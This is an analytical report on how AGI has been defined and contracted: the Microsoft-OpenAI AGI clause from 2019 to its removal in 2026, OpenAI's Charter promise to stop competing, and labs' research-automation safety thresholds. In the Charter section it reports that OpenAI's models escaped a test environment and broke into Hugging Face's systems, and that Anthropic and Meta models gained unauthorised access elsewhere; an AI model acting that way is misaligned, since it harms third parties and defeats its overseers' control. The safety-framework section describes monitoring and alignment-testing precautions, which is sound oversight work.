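These definitions are less informative about long projects, because most of the tests last minutes or hours. A good score is little evidence that a system could run a project for three months, notice that the client had changed her mind and still meet the deadline. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish how strength in each faculty relates to real-world performance, and that cognitive tests cannot replace trials of the work itself. The faculties also exclude a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, so two systems could have identical profiles even if one of them regularly ignored its instructions.

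Test scores also do not show whether anyone will use the system. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. Capability is therefore a poor guide to when workers will need help finding other jobs, though it may be a good guide to how many eventually will.

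## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's most valuable rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies revised this AGI clause twice, each time changing several of the five parts of its trigger, and then dropped it.

| Part | 2019 | Reported addition in 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
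| Quantity | Economically valuable work | Profit that OpenAI's systems could earn | Not given in the announcement | None |
| Threshold | "Most" of it | About $100 billion | Not given in the announcement | None |
| Who decides | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board, by a method that Microsoft approves | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Nobody |
| Evidence | No rules in OpenAI's public account | A forecast of profit | No rules in the announcement | None |
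| Consequence | Microsoft's licence does not cover AGI | Microsoft's exclusive rights end | Microsoft loses some rights and keeps others through 2032 | None |

### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another $1 billion. In return, according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed, Microsoft received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. OpenAI's announcement, which Willison quotes, limited the licence to "some of our pre-AGI technologies". AGI would stay with OpenAI, whose governing nonprofit aimed to make it benefit all of humanity.

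The public first saw the 36-page agreement in 2026, as a trial exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the agreement's definition of AGI: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's wording is almost the same but refers to "systems" in the plural. Under the contract, OpenAI would have needed a single system that did most such work better than people, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI.

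According to OpenAI's website in 2023, OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had achieved AGI. This let one party to the deal decide whether a condition of the deal had been met. The arrangement was less one-sided than it looks, because the board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission and not to investors, but the company it oversaw would still have gained from a declaration.

Microsoft probably accepted these terms because AGI seemed far away. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, told colleagues in early 2018 that he had seen no sign that AGI was close when he visited OpenAI the year before. Microsoft also expected to make money through Azure, its cloud service. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, noted in 2019 that the real money would come from Azure if OpenAI succeeded.

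Microsoft also had a veto over major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure. These decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. As far as the public accounts show, however, it could not stop the board from declaring AGI.

### The 2023 addition and the board that would decide

By January 2023, Microsoft had much more to lose. It was investing another $10 billion, and ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. That year, the companies reportedly added the sufficient-AGI test, which gave Microsoft a say in a decision that had belonged to OpenAI's board.

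That November, four members of the board fired Altman without consulting Microsoft. Mira Murati, their choice for interim chief executive, phoned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft had no seat on the board. Under the 2019 terms, at least, the same four people could have declared AGI with as little notice.

The episode also showed that Microsoft could influence who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, though it stood to lose more than anyone else if they decided that it had. Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's staff, which it estimated would cost roughly $25 billion, and this gave Altman an alternative to returning to OpenAI. While Altman negotiated his return, he asked Microsoft's executives about candidates for a new board, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, answered one name with "Strong strong no".

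### Why OpenAI wanted an early declaration and Microsoft a late one

A declaration of AGI would have given OpenAI sole control of technology that it otherwise had to share. OpenAI could then have sold it through Microsoft's competitors or kept it for itself. Microsoft had built products around OpenAI's models and would have had to replace those models or pay for new rights. OpenAI would therefore have benefited from an early declaration, and Microsoft from a late one or none.

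The clause was valuable to OpenAI even if OpenAI never declared AGI. Suppose a declaration that survived a court challenge would cost Microsoft $100 billion and be worth $60 billion to OpenAI. The two figures differ because Microsoft's losses would include products of no use to OpenAI. If both companies' lawyers think a declaration has a 30% chance of surviving, its expected value to OpenAI is $18 billion and its expected cost to Microsoft is $30 billion. Both companies are better off if Microsoft pays OpenAI any sum between $18 billion and $30 billion to give up the clause.

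This bargain depends on a vague definition of AGI, which gives OpenAI some chance of winning now. If the definition were so exact that everyone knew OpenAI had not reached AGI, that chance would be zero, and the clause would be worth something only because of what OpenAI might build later.

OpenAI also had good reasons to be careful about declaring AGI. It ran on Microsoft's computers, wanted more of Microsoft's money and needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise. A premature declaration could have led to years in court with its most important partner.

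### Did the stakes affect what the companies did?

In June 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had written a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" but had not released it. One of WIRED's sources said the partnership with Microsoft was a reason for holding it back. OpenAI denied this.

A single disputed account is weak evidence that the contract kept the paper from being published, since companies leave papers unpublished for many reasons. Publishing such a paper could still have caused trouble. If OpenAI had published a five-step scale and put its models on the second step, Microsoft's lawyers could have cited it to dispute a declaration of AGI. A generous description of that step could also have hurt Microsoft by helping OpenAI argue that it was close to AGI.

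The Wall Street Journal reported around the same time that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of an AI coding agent. Such a declaration would have fitted the 2019 definition badly, because only about 1% of American workers are software developers. An agent that beat every one of them would still be far from outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could have replied that an agent that writes excellent software can build programs to do other jobs, but it would have had to show that those programs worked. A coding agent had a better chance of passing the profit test, because software companies pay a great deal for help with coding.

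Microsoft reportedly pressed OpenAI to remove the clause during their negotiations that year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The criticism is reasonable, but it also served Microsoft's interests.

The stakes seem, however, to have influenced negotiators and executives much more than researchers. In March 2023, two months after the $10 billion investment, Microsoft's own researchers wrote in the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, though incomplete, version of AGI. A company carefully protecting its licence would have avoided that phrase, which Musk later used against Microsoft.

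### October 2025: an expert panel with less to decide

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to give up its capped-profit structure. It needed Microsoft's approval, as a Microsoft executive confirmed in a deposition. It also faced a deadline, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could invest billions less if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Microsoft could therefore ask for changes to the AGI clause in return for its approval. The companies signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September 2025, which gave them 45 days to settle the details.

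OpenAI (2025) announced the final terms on 28 October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, wrote that the panel's decision would trigger major shifts in how the companies shared technology and revenue. The decision would have triggered much less than a declaration under the earlier terms, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now lasted through 2032 and covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

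Suppose that the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027.

| Microsoft's position | If the panel verified AGI at the end of 2027 | If it never verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to models and products | Last through 2032 | Last through 2032 |
| Rights to confidential research methods | End at once | Last through 2030 |
| Exclusive rights to the technology, and to host OpenAI's developer services | End at once | Continue |
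| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Stops building up, though OpenAI may still owe earlier amounts | Continues |
| Limits on using OpenAI's technology to build AGI | End | Continue |

Microsoft would have kept its most useful rights. It could have kept selling products based on OpenAI's models, including the system that the panel had judged to be AGI. It would also have kept its rights to the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them.

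Microsoft's research rights included models that OpenAI built only for research or internal use. If OpenAI had trained a model to design better AI and never released it, Microsoft would have had rights to that model only until an AGI declaration was verified. After that, OpenAI could have kept its most powerful system to itself by not releasing it. A declaration was therefore still useful to OpenAI if it expected internal research to matter more than sales.

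Microsoft also stood to gain from a declaration of AGI. The 2023 terms had reportedly barred it from building its own AGI until 2030. The new agreement let it pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models were subject to computing thresholds. OpenAI gave no figure in its announcement, saying only that the thresholds were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. If the limit was ten times the largest training run, and the largest runs grew 4.5-fold each year, Microsoft could have stayed near the frontier for about a year and a half before reaching the limit.

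### What the panel could and could not fix

The panel removed the most obvious flaw in the 2019 agreement, which was that OpenAI could benefit from its own announcement of AGI. But the companies did not publish the panel's members, how they would be chosen, what evidence the panel would hear or how long it could take. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one member and those two pick a third. If the companies chose this panel the same way, the third member would often have the deciding vote on whether AGI existed.

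The panel could verify a declaration of AGI but apparently could not make one itself. It protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but the announced terms did not address a delayed one. If OpenAI had built AGI and did not declare it, perhaps because it feared regulation, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

Microsoft also stood to gain financially from delay. Press reports put its share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were $60 billion a year, Microsoft would receive $12 billion, or $1 billion for each extra month of hearings. To prolong the hearings, Microsoft could ask for more tests, question the human comparison group and insist on including physical work, all fair requests under the 2019 definition. In *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, published by Sources, the journalist Alex Heath called the panel "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

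### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round. It would pay $15 billion at first and $35 billion later if OpenAI met certain conditions. The companies redacted a milestone from the public version of the agreement. According to press reports, the milestone was AGI, but Altman denied this.

The reports are plausible but unproven. An investor might well want to pay more once a company has built AGI, since the company would then be worth more. Microsoft had a simple reason to object to a declaration of AGI, but Amazon would have mixed incentives. A declaration would require it to pay $35 billion but might also raise the price of the shares it already owned. If the money could instead follow a stock-market listing, as the Information had reported before the deal, OpenAI would have had an easier route to it than AGI, because nobody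 can reasonably dispute whether a company has listed its shares.

Amazon also had an interest in Microsoft's clause. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. They also confirmed that Azure was the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" services, which handle each request independently of earlier ones. Even requests that came through OpenAI's work with Amazon would run on Azure. Under the October terms, this exclusivity lasted until AGI, so Amazon would have benefited if the panel had verified AGI, whatever the redacted milestone was.

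### April 2026: payments without AGI

On 27 April 2026, the companies announced new terms. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Field (2026) read it the same way in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* and described the deal as even less exclusive than before.

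Whether the change in payments helped Microsoft or OpenAI depends on when the panel would have verified AGI. Suppose the payments are $10 billion a year from 2027, ignoring the cap.

| When the panel would have verified AGI | OpenAI pays under the October 2025 terms | OpenAI pays under the April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| End of 2030 | $40 billion | $40 billion |
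| End of 2035 | $90 billion | $40 billion |

The new terms cost OpenAI more if AGI came early and less if it came late. The cap made them somewhat better for OpenAI in every row. Even so, a company that was sure AGI would arrive by 2028 and that the panel would agree would not have accepted them for the payments alone. OpenAI may have doubted that it could convince the panel. It may also have cared more about the rest of the deal. Heath thought it did, because more computing from Amazon and other large cloud companies "was clearly worth more than whatever AGI meant".

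### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

While the companies were negotiating, Musk argued that the AGI clause had already been triggered. In his first lawsuit, filed in February 2024, he claimed that GPT-4 was AGI and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. He withdrew that suit and filed another in federal court in August. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* reproduces part of the federal complaint, which asked the court to declare the whole licence void. The complaint also raised the question of whether, if the licence was valid, GPT-4, two later versions of it and OpenAI's next models were AGI and therefore outside the licence.

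GPT-4 falls far short of the 2019 definition. It could not work for long without help, and it scored 27% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed. Musk would have had a stronger case under the definition from Morris and colleagues, who put ChatGPT at the first level of their scale, "Emerging AGI". A lawyer could have quoted that label and played down the fact that this level requires only the ability of an unskilled person.

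Musk was not a party to the agreement, and his company, xAI, competed with OpenAI. A ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have disrupted both Microsoft's business and OpenAI's. The case shows that a trigger can lead to claims from people neither side had in mind when writing it.

The court never had to decide the point at trial. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss Musk's claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust against OpenAI, as MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported. She dismissed two claims against Microsoft but allowed a third, which alleged that it had aided and abetted a breach. All of these claims concern what OpenAI's leaders promised and whether they kept their word, and none depends on whether a particular model was AGI.

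The trial opened on 27 April, the day Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the clause. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, the jury's verdict would only advise the judge, who would decide liability and remedies. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's return to nonprofit status. On the day of the closing arguments, The Information observed that AGI had been "ever-present in the trial" but had not been discussed directly. The judge had barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail and had told the jury that "this isn't a technical case". The trial made the 2019 definition public but produced no ruling on what it meant.

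### Was the clause a failure, or did OpenAI sell it?

One explanation for the end of the clause is that nobody can judge whether AGI has arrived. The companies tried using a board, then a profit forecast and then a panel to decide, and trusted none of them enough to keep it. This explanation fits Heath's prediction of a lawsuit and the difficulty of agreeing on what counts as "most" work.

But courts and arbitrators often rule on vague terms. Judge Friendly decided what "chicken" meant, and the Delaware courts ruled on whether Johnson & Johnson had made enough effort under a contract. A panel could easily have ruled that GPT-4 was not AGI, and it could rule that a machine that did nearly every job better than people was. The companies had seven years and large legal budgets, and could have reduced the number of hard cases between these two by agreeing on a base year, a sample of tasks and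 a group of human workers for comparison. OpenAI did not declare AGI while the panel provision was in force, so the panel was never tested.

The other explanation is that the clause was a bargaining tool, and that OpenAI gave Microsoft more certainty in exchange for freedom it wanted more than the clause. This fits the timing better. OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to post-AGI models in October 2025, when it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. It gave up the rest of the clause in April 2026, when it wanted to work more freely with Amazon and others.

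Calling this a sale has two problems. First, both deals changed many terms at once, so the value the two companies placed on the clause is unknown. Microsoft's veto alone might have won it the October changes, even if the clause had been worth very little to OpenAI. Second, there is no good evidence that OpenAI wrote the clause as a bargaining tool. In 2019, it was a small laboratory that seems to have meant what it said about keeping AGI out of a commercial licence.

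The sale still better explains how the clause ended, and the difficulty of judging AGI helps explain why a sale was possible. Nobody could be sure how a panel or a court would rule, so Microsoft had a reason to pay for certainty and OpenAI had a reason to accept definite terms. A clause set to take effect at a known time would have been harder to trade away at a low price as that time approached.

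Under either explanation, however, the clause failed at its original purpose, which was to let a nonprofit keep AGI for the benefit of humanity. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, hands its investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". The investors wail, but they have no legal recourse. In reality, the investors renegotiated before AGI arrived, and the public, which was supposed to benefit from the clause, had no vote on the new terms.

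### Brockman's announcement

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman said, "Welcome to the AGI era." He also noted that no contractual trigger remained.

Had the October 2025 terms still applied, OpenAI could have followed his words with a formal declaration. The panel would then have had to decide whether Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, and on the literal wording it would probably have sided with Microsoft. OpenAI could have pointed to Astra's near-perfect scores in mathematics and on ARC Prize's puzzles. Microsoft could have pointed to its much weaker results on AutomationBench and in Epoch's trial of its own staff's work, and argued that Astra could not do physical work such as bricklaying.

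If OpenAI's revenue had been the hypothetical $60 billion a year, the argument would have been worth $1 billion a month. In fact, Brockman's remark cost Microsoft nothing, so it had no financial reason to contradict him.

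## OpenAI's Charter and its promise to stop competing

An older OpenAI promise remained in place after the AGI clause ended. When OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with too little time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

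This commitment to stop competing and assist makes sense because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes Greg Brockman as saying in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

The promise applies before anyone has built AGI, because the race would already be over once a rival had finished. OpenAI would therefore have to act on a forecast, which is much easier to dispute than a finished system.

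### Three judgements

To apply the promise, OpenAI has to decide what counts as AGI, how close a rival is to building it, and whether that rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

The Charter defines AGI loosely enough to let OpenAI avoid its promise to stop competing in two ways. If AGI has to outperform people at physical work as well as desk work, OpenAI can argue that every rival is years away from building it. If GPT-6 Astra meets the definition, OpenAI has already built AGI, and it is too late for a rival to get close before OpenAI does.

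The promise is also ambiguous about what counts as close. The suggested condition mentions only the rival's chance of success, but the promise itself requires the rival to come close "before we do". Suppose OpenAI and a rival are level, and each has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival then has a better-than-even chance of success, but not of succeeding before OpenAI, because each is equally likely to be first. If the promise requires a better-than-even chance of being first, it applies only when one rival has pulled ahead, not in the close race that OpenAI was worried about.

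The Charter gives no test for whether a rival is safety-conscious. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. OpenAI could cite Anthropic's incident to argue that Anthropic is not careful enough to deserve its help, even if OpenAI's own record is worse. That excuse would be harder to make if the promise covered any rival at least as careful as OpenAI.

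The Charter names no outside judge for any of this. OpenAI would be deciding whether to give up its own business.

### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

In March 2026, a blogger argued that OpenAI had met its charter's condition for giving up the race and should do so. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises the argument, which relies on Sam Altman's forecasts and public rankings of AI models. The full argument has seven steps.

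1. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and assist, a value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did.
2. A project is typically close if it has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.
3. Altman's forecasts put AGI roughly two years away.
4. Models from Anthropic and Google ranked above OpenAI's best models.
5. Anthropic or Google therefore had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and was ahead of OpenAI.
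6. That company was value-aligned and safety-conscious.
7. OpenAI should therefore have stopped competing with it and started assisting it.

The argument's weakest step is inferring one company's chance of success from a forecast of when AGI will arrive and a ranking of the companies. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and that Anthropic builds it first in half of those cases. Anthropic's chance of building AGI first within two years is then only 30%, even though it is the favourite. Its chance of building AGI at all in that time is higher, since it might come second, so the argument is stronger if the promise doesn't require the rival to be first.

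The rankings are weak evidence too. Some of the best-known ones ask users which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and users may prefer an answer because it is friendlier or better laid out. Their preferences don't show that a chatbot can outperform people at most economically valuable work. A ranking also shows who is ahead today, and someone else may be ahead in two years.

Epoch AI's trial of AI models on its own staff's work is closer to the Charter's definition. In the November results, Anthropic's model beat OpenAI's, so a rival seemed to be ahead. But neither model met the employee standard, which makes it harder to argue that AGI was close.

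Altman's later forecasts support the argument less well. In an August 2026 interview cited by Not For Private Gain, he predicted that OpenAI would have what he considers AGI, at least internally, before 2027. If he is right, a rival could reach AGI first only if it were already within months of doing so.

OpenAI could also point out that its two-year condition is only what a typical condition "might be". It has announced no agreement with a rival that sets a firmer one. This makes it very hard to prove that OpenAI has broken its promise, but if OpenAI can call every case untypical, the promise commits it to nothing. If OpenAI meant the promise, it would at least explain why Anthropic or Google did not qualify. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it now regarded the commitment.

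### What the attorneys general required

Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI had written the Charter into the operating agreement of its for-profit company. Under the agreement, as quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

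The restructuring replaced that company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Without a new legal document supporting it, the Charter would have been just "a thing on OpenAI's website", as the lawyer Tyler Whitmer put it in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's nonprofit on the public's behalf, and both asked for commitments about the Charter in return for not opposing the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists as a condition that the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires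 the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter one of the key concessions the state had won.

California's memorandum is a real agreement. It sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and ends only if both sides consent in writing. If OpenAI took the Charter off its website, the state would have a strong case. The case would be much harder to win if OpenAI left the Charter up but kept competing with a rival that was close to AGI. The state would have to win the argument about all three judgements, then persuade a court that the promise required OpenAI to do something in particular, even though its specifics were still to be worked out.

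OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consents to any change to the mission in the company's "Delaware charter". This is the certificate of incorporation, which legally created the company, not the OpenAI Charter, so the notice rule doesn't seem to cover an edit to the stop-and-assist commitment. The memorandum identifies the OpenAI Charter by its web address without reproducing the text, so a dispute over an edited version might begin with which version California had agreed to.

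The certificate does not contain the commitment, and Not For Private Gain concluded in November 2025 that it would have to for the commitment to be legally binding. This may be slightly overstated, because the two states can still try to enforce their conditions. But a promise in the certificate would be much stronger. Before the restructuring, Whitmer had recommended putting it there, partly so that investors could not later claim to be surprised when OpenAI stopped competing.

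The certificate also requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Since OpenAI made the promise out of concern for safety, an attorney general could argue that the decision to leave a race is a safety issue. OpenAI could reply that it is a business decision, and it has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Which reading applies could decide the outcome, because stopping would cost shareholders a great deal and the nonprofit would probably lose its warrant for extra shares.

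### AGI is no longer reserved for the nonprofit

The attorneys general kept the Charter but not an earlier rule that gave OpenAI's nonprofit control of AGI. In May 2023, Altman told the US Congress that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Under that rule, the nonprofit could have subsidised access to AGI, handed control of it to a government body or decided not to sell it at all. Microsoft's licence was consistent with the rule because it did not extend to AGI.

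Under the new structure, the arrival of AGI does not change who controls OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice.

A power to halt releases is much narrower than a right to govern AGI. Suppose OpenAI builds a system that designs medicines better than any laboratory can. The committee could block its release if it could also design poisons, but would have no obvious reason to step in if the system were safe and the company planned to sell it only to the highest bidder. Under the old rule, the nonprofit could have offered the system to every hospital at cost.

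The nonprofit could still replace the company's directors if it disliked their plans, but in September 2026 nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board.

### Has OpenAI replaced the Charter?

On 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause, OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist commitment is not among them.

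| | Charter (2018) | "Our principles" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AGI | 12 | 2, in a text more than twice as long |
| What OpenAI would do about other AGI projects | Stop competing with one and start assisting it | Collaborate with them for "periods" to solve serious problems before going further |
| Suggested condition | A better-than-even chance of success in two years | None |
| Strength of the wording | "We commit" | "We expect" |

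The press took this as a change of direction. For example, heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described Altman as rewriting the company's principles. OpenAI (2026) encouraged that impression in June by publishing a policy agenda that described the company's work as "guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones.

The Charter still stands, however. Altman did not say the new principles replaced it. OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, with the commitment intact, in June, and Not For Private Gain found it there again in September. OpenAI's agreement with California also bars the company from dropping the Charter without the state's consent. OpenAI now has two sets of principles, and only the older set is part of its agreements with the attorneys general.

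It is less clear whether OpenAI still intends to keep the promise. Altman wrote that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, so by his own standard OpenAI should announce it if it has dropped the promise. Not For Private Gain asked for a clear answer in the company's first annual report on its mission. The attorneys general also required that report, which had not appeared by September.

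OpenAI's view of competition seems to have changed as well. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that, from a commercial perspective, "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is compatible with the concern about a race in the Charter, since competition can both spread power and rush safety work. But it shows a drawback of the promise. If OpenAI stopped competing and gave its researchers and computers to the leading rival, that rival would become far more powerful than any AI company is now.

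### Promises by other laboratories

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have publicly promised to stop competing when a rival gets close to AGI. The commitments in their safety frameworks depend mainly on what their own models can do.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and Altman quickly supported him. OpenAI then revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. An advantage of a joint slowdown over the Charter's promise is that nobody has to define AGI or decide which company deserves to win, but each company has to trust the others to slow down too.

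Both approaches could conflict with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing not to compete. Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, and OpenAI might need the same help to keep its promise. It could stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would require an agreement, and regulators might object if two leading AI companies agreed that one would leave the market.

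## Safety thresholds measured in researchers' work

The leading laboratories' safety frameworks set out the precautions each company will take as its AI improves. Each company judges its own models under these frameworks, whereas OpenAI would have to judge a rival to keep the Charter's promise. The frameworks mostly do not use the word AGI, but each has a research-automation threshold, which depends on how much AI research the company's models can do or speed up. This is in effect a labour-substitution definition for a single occupation. The frameworks also set thresholds for other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons.

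### The wording of the thresholds

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company's models can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", meaning within a factor of five. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, an AI system that did the same work for $4 million would count. The system would not save money, but a laboratory might still buy it because running more copies of a model is much easier than finding more good researchers.

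The second way is for AI progress to become twice as fast, probably because of automated research. Anthropic may count either an expected or an observed doubling. It measures the doubling against the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must be likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

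OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model reaches the lower level, High, when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 (quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). The upper level, Critical, requires either an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist, or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

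The 2025 wording of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" could mean one team or every team, and automating every team would be much harder.

| Threshold | What AI must do | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, logs of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports |
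| OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Surpass human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time | Safeguards during development, even if OpenAI plans no release |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Do the work of any team improving AI, at similar cost | Strong security against theft of the model |

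Anthropic's precautions are the most detailed. It plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research and test whether its models have acquired dangerous goals. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. For example, it recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that even the most capable governments could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

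Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI's Charter covered the opposite situation, promising that OpenAI would stop competing when it was behind.

### Why AI research?

If the leading laboratories employed 10,000 AI researchers, those researchers would be about 0.006% of American workers, so replacing them all would barely affect a test based on "most economically valuable work". But automating their work could speed up the automation of everything else. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its policy's focus on AI research, since faster AI progress could bring forward dangers in weapons development, robotics and other fields.

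Researchers' work is also unusually easy for a laboratory to observe. It employs the researchers, knows what they cost and keeps a record of the code they write. It can give an AI system a real task that a researcher recently completed and ask that researcher to judge the result. OpenAI would find it much harder to learn whether its models could replace bookkeepers worldwide.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found that outsiders' evidence about automated AI research depends on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. The public can look up employment figures for bookkeepers, but not the share of a laboratory's research done by its models.

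### Surveys and task tests

One way to judge whether AI has reached a safety threshold measured in researchers' work is to ask the researchers. According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. People are bad at such estimates. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

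Anthropic relied on an even smaller survey for its February 2026 risk report. Its models had done so well on task tests that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the answers of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence, though it agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low.

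Task tests are more objective, but models keep saturating them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is also much easier than deciding which result is worth looking for.

Anthropic has also tried to test that kind of judgement. It took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared the researcher's next step with the one its model suggested. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This is more impressive than another exam result, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that the experiment used difficult moments. People may choose worst at those moments, and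 a model that beats them there could still be worse at planning a whole project.

### Claude's share of the code and the research

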